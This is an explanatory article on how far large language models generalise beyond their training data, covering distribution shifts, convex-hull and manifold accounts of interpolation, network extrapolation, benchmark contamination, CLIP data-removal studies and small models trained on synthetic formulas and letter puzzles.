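# How far large language models generalise beyond their training data

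## What it means for a model to go beyond its training data

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns its abilities from examples, mostly from the internet, rather than from rules programmed by hand. It must then handle requests that match none of those examples exactly, and researchers call success on such new inputs generalisation. Some generalisation is routine. A spam filter, for example, works on new emails because they resemble older ones. How far generalisation reaches is much less clear. Language models now write software, answer legal questions and solve mathematics problems, but each achievement could be different in kind from what the training data contained, or something the data had more or less covered.

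### How a model learns, and when

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The *Transparency Hub*, where the AI company Anthropic documents its Claude models, describes the same order for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026), with pretraining on "large, diverse datasets" followed by "substantial post-training".

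After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, but it can still pick up a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three invented nouns with invented plurals will usually supply the plural of a fourth. An agent is a model that acts in steps, calling a tool such as a web browser, reading the result and choosing the next step. The software that supplies its tools and memory is called a harness. In-context learning and agents both complicate the question of what counts as going beyond the training data, because a model may have access to information when it answers that was absent from that data.

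### Distribution, support and manifold

Someone learning to drive in a dry town might have most lessons in sunshine, some in rain, and one in a hundred in snow. These frequencies correspond to a model's training distribution, which is a probability distribution that could have generated the training examples. The distribution's support is the set of situations with a probability above zero. Here it includes driving in snow, but not driving on the left if the whole country drives on the right.

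Many researchers think that real data in general lies near a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs, and they call this surface the data manifold. For example, a colour photograph of a million pixels is a list of three million numbers, and numbers picked at random give coloured static. In photographs of one person's face, nearly all the numbers change when the head turns or the light fades, but only a few things are varying, so the photographs lie near a surface with few dimensions.

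An out-of-distribution input or task is one that is very unlikely, or impossible, under the training distribution. Interpolation means producing answers for cases between the training examples, and extrapolation means producing answers for cases beyond them. Both definitions require a space in which to locate the cases, which is why people still dispute whether language models interpolate or extrapolate.

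### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

Suppose the driver moves to a mountain village where it snows every other day. This is a density shift, because nothing there is strictly new but the frequencies have changed. A move to Britain is a support shift, because driving on the left could not have come up in any lesson. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) define both shifts formally in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. In their density experiments, the training and test distributions have the same support but spread probability over it differently. In their support experiments, the two supports do not overlap.

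The difference matters because mathematics offers some protection against a density shift and none against a support shift. Write P(x) for the probability of input x in training, Q(x) for its probability in use, and e(x) for the model's error on it. Then

error in use = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x) e(x) ≤ r × error in training,

where r is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x). For the driver, snow goes from one day in a hundred to one in two, so r is 50. If the driver failed on 1% of training days, the failure rate in the village is at most 50%. It can really be that bad, too: if every failure happened in snow, a 1% average was hiding total incompetence at something rare. Under a support shift P(x) is zero for some inputs, the ratio is infinite, and the inequality guarantees nothing.

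The same reasoning applies to whole tasks, because in-context learning is a kind of generalisation to new tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) explains that a shift can happen at the level of tasks as well as single examples. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) applies the ratio r to tasks and finds that the guarantee weakens as a test task moves away from the most common training tasks. Training on a wider spread of tasks slows this weakening but somewhat reduces performance on the common ones.

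*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrates behaviour outside the support with a toy language defined by two rules: each string has equally many a's and b's, and no a follows a b. Its strings are therefore ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero, and nothing in the training data determines how a model should continue it. A model could still follow the counting rule by adding two b's. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, followed the counting rule for 43.7% of such prompts after training on this language, while an untrained one never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with extra examples, which were helpful in one case and misleading in the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal error on normal test strings but behaved very differently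 on the impossible prompts. An ordinary test score therefore cannot show what a model will do outside the support, because that depends on which of many equally good solutions training happens to produce.

For real language models, "impossible" is too strong a word, since almost any string might appear somewhere on the web. Reizinger and colleagues show that a test score can still fail to reveal whether a model can learn from its prompt. In one mathematical setting, they take a model that can do this and construct another that cannot, but whose average predictive performance is arbitrarily close to the first model's. Long prompts of the relevant kind are so improbable that failing on them barely changes the average.

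A model can also fail under new conditions because the correct answer to a familiar question has changed. For example, it may give last year's tax rate after the rate has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this concept shift and distinguishes it from changes in the inputs. The everyday shifts it lists include a medical model moving to another hospital and a language model encountering new laws.

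### Why "in" and "out" depend on the description

There are about 8 × 10²³ ways to choose two twelve-digit numbers to add. A training set could contain only a tiny fraction of them, so such a sum is almost certainly new as a string of characters, even though the procedure for solving it is ordinary school arithmetic. Whether the sum counts as out-of-distribution therefore depends on whether it is described as a string or as a procedure.

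In their experiment, Voigt and colleagues place every program in two spaces, one based on the structure of its code and the other on the curve it computes. The expressions x + x and 2 × x, for example, have different structures but compute the same curve. A test program can therefore be far from the training set in one space and very close to it in the other.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask when such differences are harmless. In their example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then shown a cat with a yellow pixel in that corner. The pixel puts the photograph outside the support, but the photograph is ordinary in every way that bears on cats and dogs, so nobody seriously expects the network to fail. Yet the training photographs fit equally well with a perverse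 rule that gives the correct answer when the pixel is red and swaps the answers when it is yellow. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same riddle in 1946. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue thereafter, and the observations alone give no reason to prefer one word to the other.

Aaronson and colleagues answer with sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features. Predicting that a stone is green requires knowing only that it is an emerald, while predicting its colour from "grue" requires the date as well. They prove that if the true rule uses at most k of n features, then with enough examples every such rule that fits the training data will also have low error in use, provided that training and use look alike on the features that the true rule and the learned rule depend on. The other features may differ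 in any way. The number of examples needed grows roughly as (d + k log n)/ε, where ε is the tolerated error and d measures how flexible the rules are. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of n, adding many irrelevant features requires few extra examples.

This explains the yellow pixel well, but it assumes a given list of features. Goodman argued that people who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues partly address this problem by extending the theorem to combinations of features, so the result no longer depends on one choice of coordinates. A more practical obstacle with a language model is that nobody has a full list of the features it relies on.

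Unfamiliarity also comes in degrees. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 82.10% correctly with clean text, 74.85% with errors in 5% of the words and 68.78% with errors in 75%. More than half the loss had occurred by the 5% level, but no error rate marks the edge of the training distribution. Web text is full of typos, so to be sure that a model's training data contained none, Suresh and colleagues had to train a small model on clean synthetic children's stories.

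### Four ways to a correct answer

If the input alone is not enough to determine what is new, one can look at how the model produced its answer, for example when it adds 36 and 59 to get 95.

| Route | What the training data contained | How the answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "36 + 59 = 95" | The model reproduces the line |
| Small change to a known case | "36 + 58 = 94", but not this sum | The model starts from the neighbouring answer and adds one |
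| Recombination | Single-digit sums and the carrying rule, with other numbers | The model assembles known steps for these two numbers |
| New abstraction | Counting objects in heaps, no written arithmetic | The model arrives at the idea of grouping by tens and adds with it |

The output is the same in all four rows, so telling them apart requires evidence about the training data or the model's internal workings.

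In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere and a sample of five million of their pretraining documents. For each of 80 questions, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. On factual questions, the answer often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). On simple mathematics questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Instead, documents that influenced one calculation tended to influence others of the same type with different numbers, and many demonstrated the method in formulas or code. This suggests that the models were using a reusable procedure rather than recalling answers. However, the sample was a small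 part of the pretraining data, and the models already did well on these tasks, so the result can't be extended to hard or unusual reasoning.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step representing Texas, which then led to Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model was combining two known facts rather than recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. The swap is stronger evidence of this than a correct answer could be, although Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

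Anthropic also traced how a model adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. It seems to have learned this explanation from people and its actual method from practice during training. So training can produce a procedure that the text did not spell out. But the model already has that procedure when a user types the sum, and is only applying it. Forming an abstraction while solving a single unfamiliar problem would be a different achievement and harder to demonstrate, partly because people can always restate a new idea as a combination of old ones.

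### Secret data and contaminated tests

Separating recall from the other routes would be far easier if the training data were open for inspection, but for the leading models it is not. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. It puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens, names one large public dataset (Common Crawl, an archive of web pages), and describes the sites that OpenAI's own crawler visited only by category, such as "legal and government resources". The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls and that most did not state which version of Common Crawl they used. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*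 (2025), which scores 13 companies, likewise found training data to be persistently opaque. Without access to the data, nobody can measure how far a test problem lies from it, and it is also harder to judge AI discoveries in mathematics and science.

It also makes contamination hard to rule out. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, so a high score partly reflects earlier exposure to the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a prominent case. The benchmark consists of 500 repairs to real open-source software. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification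 number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Exact copies of test questions are easier to detect in training data than reworded ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They searched that data for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems. Standard filters look mostly for matching text. All the filters they tried, combined, removed 11% of the reworded CodeForces copies and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

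Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples each, with and without reworded copies of puzzles from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Each copied puzzle appeared four times, a rate they had derived from the real corpus. The copies raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR puzzles that had no copy in the data. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The rate per puzzle may be realistic, but with 125 puzzles copied at once, MuSR material made up a twentieth of the training set, which seems a lot for one benchmark. For Olmo, part of the difference came from the model trained without copies getting worse.

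### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of dependence on familiar material is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on familiar cases − accuracy on matched unfamiliar cases.

Comparing a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions shows the effect of familiarity only if the two sets are matched in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% on last year's exam, which is widely available online, and 70% on this year's. If a student who had seen neither exam would also score 20 points lower on this year's, difficulty alone could explain the gap. Experimenters can match the sets by dividing one pool of questions at random or by altering details that should not affect difficulty. They can also check the match by giving both sets to people or models that have seen neither.

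Each way of matching familiar and unfamiliar tasks can go wrong. In the typo experiment, the questions are the same with and without errors. At a 5% typo rate, Suresh and colleagues measured a drop of 4.8 points for GPT-5-thinking-nano (91.26% to 86.45%) and 15.7 points for the older Llama 3.1 8B. But a typo can also destroy information, so some of the loss would remain even if the model were used to typos. Faulty tests also distort the comparison. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI had previously recommended, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, many because hidden tests reject correct solutions. If the unfamiliar set has more such tasks than the familiar one, models will score lower on it for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

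A small gap between scores on seen and unseen examples can also mislead. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of a random half of the MuSR puzzles, its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other. The 0.6-point gap is well within the margin of error, so by that measure the model generalised almost perfectly. But its score on a different set of detective puzzles did not change. The model had apparently learned how MuSR puzzles work and little else, although its score on the detective set was so close to guessing that the comparison is weak. A matched gap measures generalisation only across the differences between the two sets, and random halves of the same benchmark differ little.

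Spiesberger and colleagues themselves raise the objection that shallow generalisation may be enough in practice if a company can bring every common task into the training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives some support to this, since it mentions experienced professionals hired to create data representing "real-world knowledge work".

One view is that language models succeed on tasks that resemble many examples in their training data, by recalling those examples, changing them slightly or recombining them in limited ways. On this view, models improve mainly because developers train them on more of the world's tasks. The opposing view is that training on enough varied data produces procedures general enough to work on problems unlike any in that data. How much this disagreement matters for paid work depends on how much of that work is new.

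## Whether new inputs lie between the training examples

One explanation for the success of neural networks is that they interpolate between their training examples. One way to check this is to treat each example as a point in space. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and one can test whether a new picture lies between the training pictures. The answer depends heavily on how one defines "between".

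### The convex hull

Imagine training points as pins in a board, with a rubber band stretched around them. The region inside the band is their convex hull. More exactly, a point x is in the convex hull of x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1.

Suppose the training points are the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside the hull because it is the average of all four. The point (2.5, 2) is outside because no average of numbers up to 2 can be 2.5. If new points are equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 3 on each axis, one in 9 will fall inside the square. In a blog post explaining the convex hull argument, the researcher Laura Ruis (2021) extends this example to three dimensions, where the square becomes a cube and contains one point in 27. In ten dimensions, the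 equivalent shape has 1,024 corners and contains one point in 59,049.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction for points inside the convex hull of the training set and extrapolation as prediction for points outside it. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation in this sense almost never happens. Their main theorem concerns points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. This threshold is 3.2 points for 10 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

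The first of these figures cannot be right, since it takes at least eleven points to enclose any volume in ten dimensions. This is partly because the theorem describes a limit for large d, but the formula also answers a different question. Balestriero and colleagues take it from Bárány and Füredi (1988), who asked in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* when all N random points are corners of their own hull. As N grows, this fails as soon as one point falls inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull contains most new points. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) gives the thresholds for a hull to fill most of a ball or a cube, which for evenly spread points is the same as containing most new ones.

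| Number of points needed | Formula | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated by Balestriero and colleagues | 2^(d/2)/d | 3.2 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| To fill most of a ball | d^(d/2) | 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| To fill most of a cube | 2.14^d | about 2,000 | about 10³³ |

These formulas also describe limiting behaviour, so the figures for ten dimensions are rough. Still, the correction strengthens the argument, because far more data is needed for the hull to contain most new points than Balestriero and colleagues claimed.

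They also tested real images, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (over a million labelled photographs). They kept only a small patch from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, and was negligible long before they reached full images. Adding the remaining pixels could not have raised it again, because an image inside the hull when all its pixels are counted is also inside when only some are.

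A trained network converts an image's pixels into features, numbers that are more useful than the pixels for telling objects apart. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new images lie between old ones in the features of ResNet18, an image network that produces 512 of them. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. An untrained version of the network gave almost the same figures (91%, 30% and 3%), so training had not brought new images inside the hull.

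Yet networks classify such images well, so whether an image lies outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will fail on it. This is the main conclusion Balestriero and colleagues draw. Their title is not evidence that networks can do new kinds of things, because under their definition even classifying an ordinary photograph of a cat is extrapolation.

### Interpolation along a curved manifold

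A new input can be outside the convex hull of the training data and still lie between training examples, as the tip of a clock's minute hand shows. Suppose the training data contains the tip's position at each of the 60 minute marks. The hull is then a polygon with straight sides, and the circle bulges beyond them, so half a minute past any mark the tip is outside the hull by 0.14% of the hand's length. More training points would shrink this distance, but a tip between two of them would still be outside. Along the circle, which is a one-dimensional manifold, the tip lies between two known positions, so the new position is an interpolation.

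Balestriero and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations. They drew data from a one-dimensional curve, and the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through.

One reply to the hull argument, associated with the AI researcher François Chollet, is that networks interpolate along the data manifold. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher's overview of a chapter in Chollet's textbook, explains that training gives a network a smooth approximation of this manifold, which lets it interpolate between the points it has seen. Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of the chapter, adds that a continuous path along the manifold connects any two inputs on it. For example, if two photographs show the same person facing left and facing right, averaging them pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that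 looks like no real photograph, while following the manifold from one to the other shows the head turning.

On this account, good performance depends on how densely the training data covers the manifold. This explains why networks handle new photographs of familiar things, which the hull definition isn't meant to explain. It also predicts that networks will fail where the data doesn't cover the manifold. But nobody has mapped the manifold of photographs, let alone that of legal arguments, so it's too easy to call every success interpolation and every failure a gap in coverage. The hull test at least gives a definite answer for any dataset.

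The two sides can therefore agree on the results of every experiment so far and still disagree about whether to call them interpolation. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the dispute as a stand-in for a deeper one about whether networks understand anything, and attributes part of the confusion to the lack of shared terminology. Applying the hull test to features does not settle the dispute either, because a manifold can still be curved after a network has converted images into features. A new image can then be outside the hull while lying between its neighbours along the curve.

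Neither definition distinguishes going further in a known direction from going in a new one. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a third term, hyperpolation, for estimating values outside the subspace or manifold that contains the existing data. Suppose someone has seen only mixtures of red and yellow paint, with between 30% and 70% red. A half-and-half mixture is interpolation, 90% red is extrapolation along the same line, and adding blue is hyperpolation because it leaves that line. The hull definition would put the last two in the same category. Ord suggests that current AI systems lack fundamental creativity because their ability to hyperpolate is limited.

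### Beyond the edge of the training range

When the input is a single number, there is no dispute over what "between" means. If the training inputs run from −1 to 1, then 0.3 is between them and 5 is not.

A plain network, or multilayer perceptron, passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. For a network with one input, the graph of the output is a chain of straight segments, and training moves the joints and tilts the segments until the chain follows the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with networks trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. With more training points, the error inside that range fell almost tenfold, but the number of joints barely changed. The extra data only improved the placement of the joints. Outside the range, there is no data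 to guide their placement, so the last segment continues in a straight line.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on quadratic functions with inputs between −1 and 1 and tested them as far out as 10. In the simplest case, y = x², the segments follow the parabola closely inside the training range. At x = 1 the parabola has a slope of 2, so a network whose last segment matches that slope will continue along the line y = 2x − 1. It gives 3 instead of 4 at x = 2 and 9 instead of 25 at x = 5, errors that a test confined to the training range would miss.

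If a network's output along a line is made of finitely many straight segments, it must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues showed that this happens almost at once. They proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer network, the slope along any line out from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. They then tested ordinary trained networks, using more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. For each, they followed the network's predictions outwards from the edge of the training data in 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to them. The fit had an R² above 0.99 (1 would be perfectly straight) in more than 96% of cases.

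Extrapolating in a straight line works if the true function is linear, but the training data must still vary in every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or allowed it only positive values, the networks could go wrong even on a linear function. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, which gives a network no way to learn what a camel looks like elsewhere.

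Two-layer networks extrapolated x² well when Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with units that square their input. Such a network can only produce quadratic functions, and three points determine a quadratic in one variable, so a network that is right between −1 and 1 is right everywhere. Four-layer versions did not extrapolate well, because squaring a square produces higher powers, and many functions with higher powers are nearly the same inside the training range but differ outside it.

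The same idea works for more interesting problems. To find the shortest route through a road network, a standard algorithm repeatedly updates its estimate for each junction:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

Xu and colleagues used a graph neural network, in which each junction receives information from its neighbours. When they built the step of taking the minimum over neighbours into the network, it only had to learn an addition, which is linear. After training on graphs with 20 to 40 junctions, it performed well on graphs with 50 to 70. A version that summed over neighbours instead did much worse on the larger graphs. For planets moving under gravity, they improved performance by adding an input calculated from the masses and positions. This gave the network no new information, but it no longer had to learn the nonlinear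 step.

In each case, people who already knew the form of the answer had built part of it in. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the general reason this is necessary. Flexible networks assume almost nothing about the process that produced their data, so they can fit nearly anything inside the training range but have little basis for predictions outside it. An added assumption provides that basis only if it is right, and units suited to one function, for example, did poorly on others.

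These experiments used networks of two to four layers, and more recent results are more encouraging. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks generalise much further from their training distribution than pessimistic guarantees imply. It also proves that accurate extrapolation is possible for sufficiently smooth functions, and that extra dimensions can help if the function becomes smoother in each successive one. But smoothness does not ensure that a given network will extrapolate well, since a ReLU network still fails on the parabola, which is perfectly smooth.

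Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover modern language models, which are not plain ReLU networks, so it does not imply that a language model must fail on any problem larger than those in its training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a wide range of data may get around the limit by teaching a network useful nonlinear steps and by giving unfamiliar inputs internal representations that resemble those of familiar ones. The later layers could then receive a representation well within the range they were trained on, even when the text itself is far outside the training data.

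### Removing images from the training data

If distance from the training data matters, deleting the nearest training examples should make a model perform worse. Researchers could test this at scale with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and it classifies a new picture by finding the best-matching description. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, but others had trained versions of the model on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

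CLIP was surprisingly good at recognising drawings. Models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same kinds of objects, and CLIP did much better. But CLIP was trained on web images, which include many sketches, so the test might not have been new to it. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in the web dataset LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% for sketches with no close counterpart in the training data to 69% for those with a duplicate.

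For each test sketch, they then found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the training data no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They retrained CLIP from scratch, and its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so the deleted images accounted for roughly 15% of CLIP's advantage.

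This result was weaker evidence of generalisation than it looked, because of a limitation in the deletion that Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged. Removing the sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch still left sketches of cats, horses and chairs, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn how sketches work.

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. When they applied the classifiers to a training set from the 2023 study, they found that at least 6.4% of the supposedly cleaned images were renditions. They then trained CLIP on three sets of about 57 million images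 each and tested it on natural images and renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of the web images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. Discarding ambiguous images does not explain the loss, since the training set in the middle row lacks them too. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so adding more natural images did not reduce it.

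Some of what CLIP learns from photographs still carries over to drawings. An accuracy of 17.81% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But the 17.81% may overstate how much carries over. The classifier for natural images was set to be right 98% of the time, so around a million of the 57 million training images could have been something else.

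The two studies' measurements are compatible, although the 2024 study presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. CLIP can do without the closest training examples, but it loses most of its skill with drawings when the whole style is missing from the training data. One explanation is that CLIP combines what it learns about dogs from photographs with what it learns about drawing from sketches of other things. The 2023 study raises this possibility but could not test it, because its deletions left some sketches of nearly everything.

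Both studies used small versions of CLIP, a 2021 model, and neither shows how well a current system would do if a style were missing from billions of training images. They do show that the result depends heavily on which images are removed. CLIP still seemed to generalise well after losing 4% of its training data for being similar to the test images, but it seemed to generalise poorly when images were removed by style. Running the style test on a language model would require deciding what counts as a style and finding every example of it in the training data, which outsiders can't do when that data is secret.

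## Small models trained on fully known data

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can instead train a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves. They choose exact rules, such as those of a simple formula language or a set of letter puzzles, and produce every training example from them. Because the model has no other training data, the researchers can rule out contamination and calculate how far each test case lies from the training set. The drawback is that the model and its data are far simpler than a commercial language model and the web.

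### Formulas generated from a grammar

Voigt and colleagues, who distinguish density shifts from support shifts, tested both using arithmetic formulas, which they treat as small computer programs. Their grammar, a set of rules for building valid expressions, starts from an input x. A program can combine two expressions with +, −, × or ÷, or apply a sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm or square root to one. Valid programs include x, sin(x) and x × sin(x) − exp(cos(x)). The grammar contains no numbers, but programs can produce some of them, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1.

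They listed every program with up to six operators and discarded those with too few valid outputs for inputs between −10 and 10, which left about 7 million. The model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and must write a program that reproduces them all. Given pairs such as (1, 2), (2, 6) and (3, 12), it could write x × x + x.

Voigt and colleagues created a density shift by changing how often different kinds of program appeared. Programs are spread unevenly through both the space of structures and the space of curves, so a random sample contains many that are nearly alike. To favour unusual programs, they made each program's chance of selection proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. They built one training set with varied structures, one with varied curves, and one with both. Each contained a million programs and had a matching test set of 1,000 programs held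 back from training. The table gives the share of test programs that each model solved at the first attempt.

| Training set | Test: varied in both | Test: varied curves | Test: varied structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Varied curves | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Varied in both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as a rise from about 10% to about 19% when the training data is more diverse. The 10% is what the model trained on varied curves scored on the other two tests. The model trained on varied structures scored 13% to 16%, which is closer to the diverse model, but the diverse model still did better, even on the test of varied structures. All three training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. However, the model trained on varied curves did far better than the diverse model on the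 test of varied curves.

The general guarantee for density shifts doesn't usefully limit the failure rate here, because the model trained on varied curves failed on 69.5% of programs from its own distribution. Once some kind of program is 1.44 times as common in the new test, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate reaches 100%.

To test the support shift, Voigt and colleagues drew a sphere around the centre of each space, large enough to contain 80% of the programs. They trained models only on programs inside the sphere, then tested them on new programs inside and outside it. In the space of curves, the models solved 13.1% both inside and outside the sphere. In the space of structures, success fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative loss of about 30%. The models could produce unfamiliar curves using familiar kinds of expression, but they were worse at writing unfamiliar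 kinds of expression.

Voigt and colleagues' conclusion that transformers "severely struggle" with extrapolation seems too strong, because the models kept about 70% of their success in a region with no training examples. Some of the loss may also occur because programs with unusual structures are harder for any model to find. Training another model on programs from that region would show how much harder they are.

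Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. After a density shift, the programs that a model solved were closer on average than the ones it failed on, and they describe the models' method as a kind of fuzzy retrieval. The result suggests this, but programs near many others may simply be easier. Larger models did better on every test, although each equal gain required multiplying the computation, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened. Even the largest model had only eight layers and trained within a day on one graphics processor. The models also had to write each program directly, without working through intermediate steps.

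### Known steps in a new combination

Current language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this reasoning works when the task, length or format changes. Their tasks use short strings of letters and two operations. "Replace" swaps each letter for the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task specifies two operations in order, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer.

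Two operations give four possible tasks: replace twice, shift twice, replace then shift, and shift then replace. On tasks from its training data, the model got both the intermediate string and the answer right 100% of the time. That rate fell to 0.01% when Zhao and colleagues trained the model on the other three tasks and tested it on shifting twice. It was 0% when they trained the model only on replacing twice and tested it on tasks that included a shift. The 0% result proves little, because the training data had no examples of shifting from which the model could learn what the instruction means.

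The fourth task is a fair test of recombination. Replacing ABCD twice should give NOPQ and then ABCD again, because two moves of 13 places go right round the alphabet. A model trained on the other three tasks always wrote the intermediate string correctly, but its final answer was almost always wrong. It tended to follow the most similar task it knew, a replacement and then a shift, which turns NOPQ into OPQN. In its training data, a shift had always followed when the first step was a replacement. The model had therefore learned a pattern that fitted all its examples, and the three tasks did not require it to treat the second instruction as a separate choice.

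Another of the failures was hardly a failure, because the model got every final answer right. It had been trained only on replacing and then shifting, and was tested on the same operations in the opposite order. It scored 0% for the complete chain because every intermediate string was wrong, but the order of the operations doesn't affect the final result.

The model quickly learned the missing task with a little further training, in which about 15 of every 100,000 examples came from that task. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that success depends on similar patterns in the training data. It also suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it the operations from scratch.

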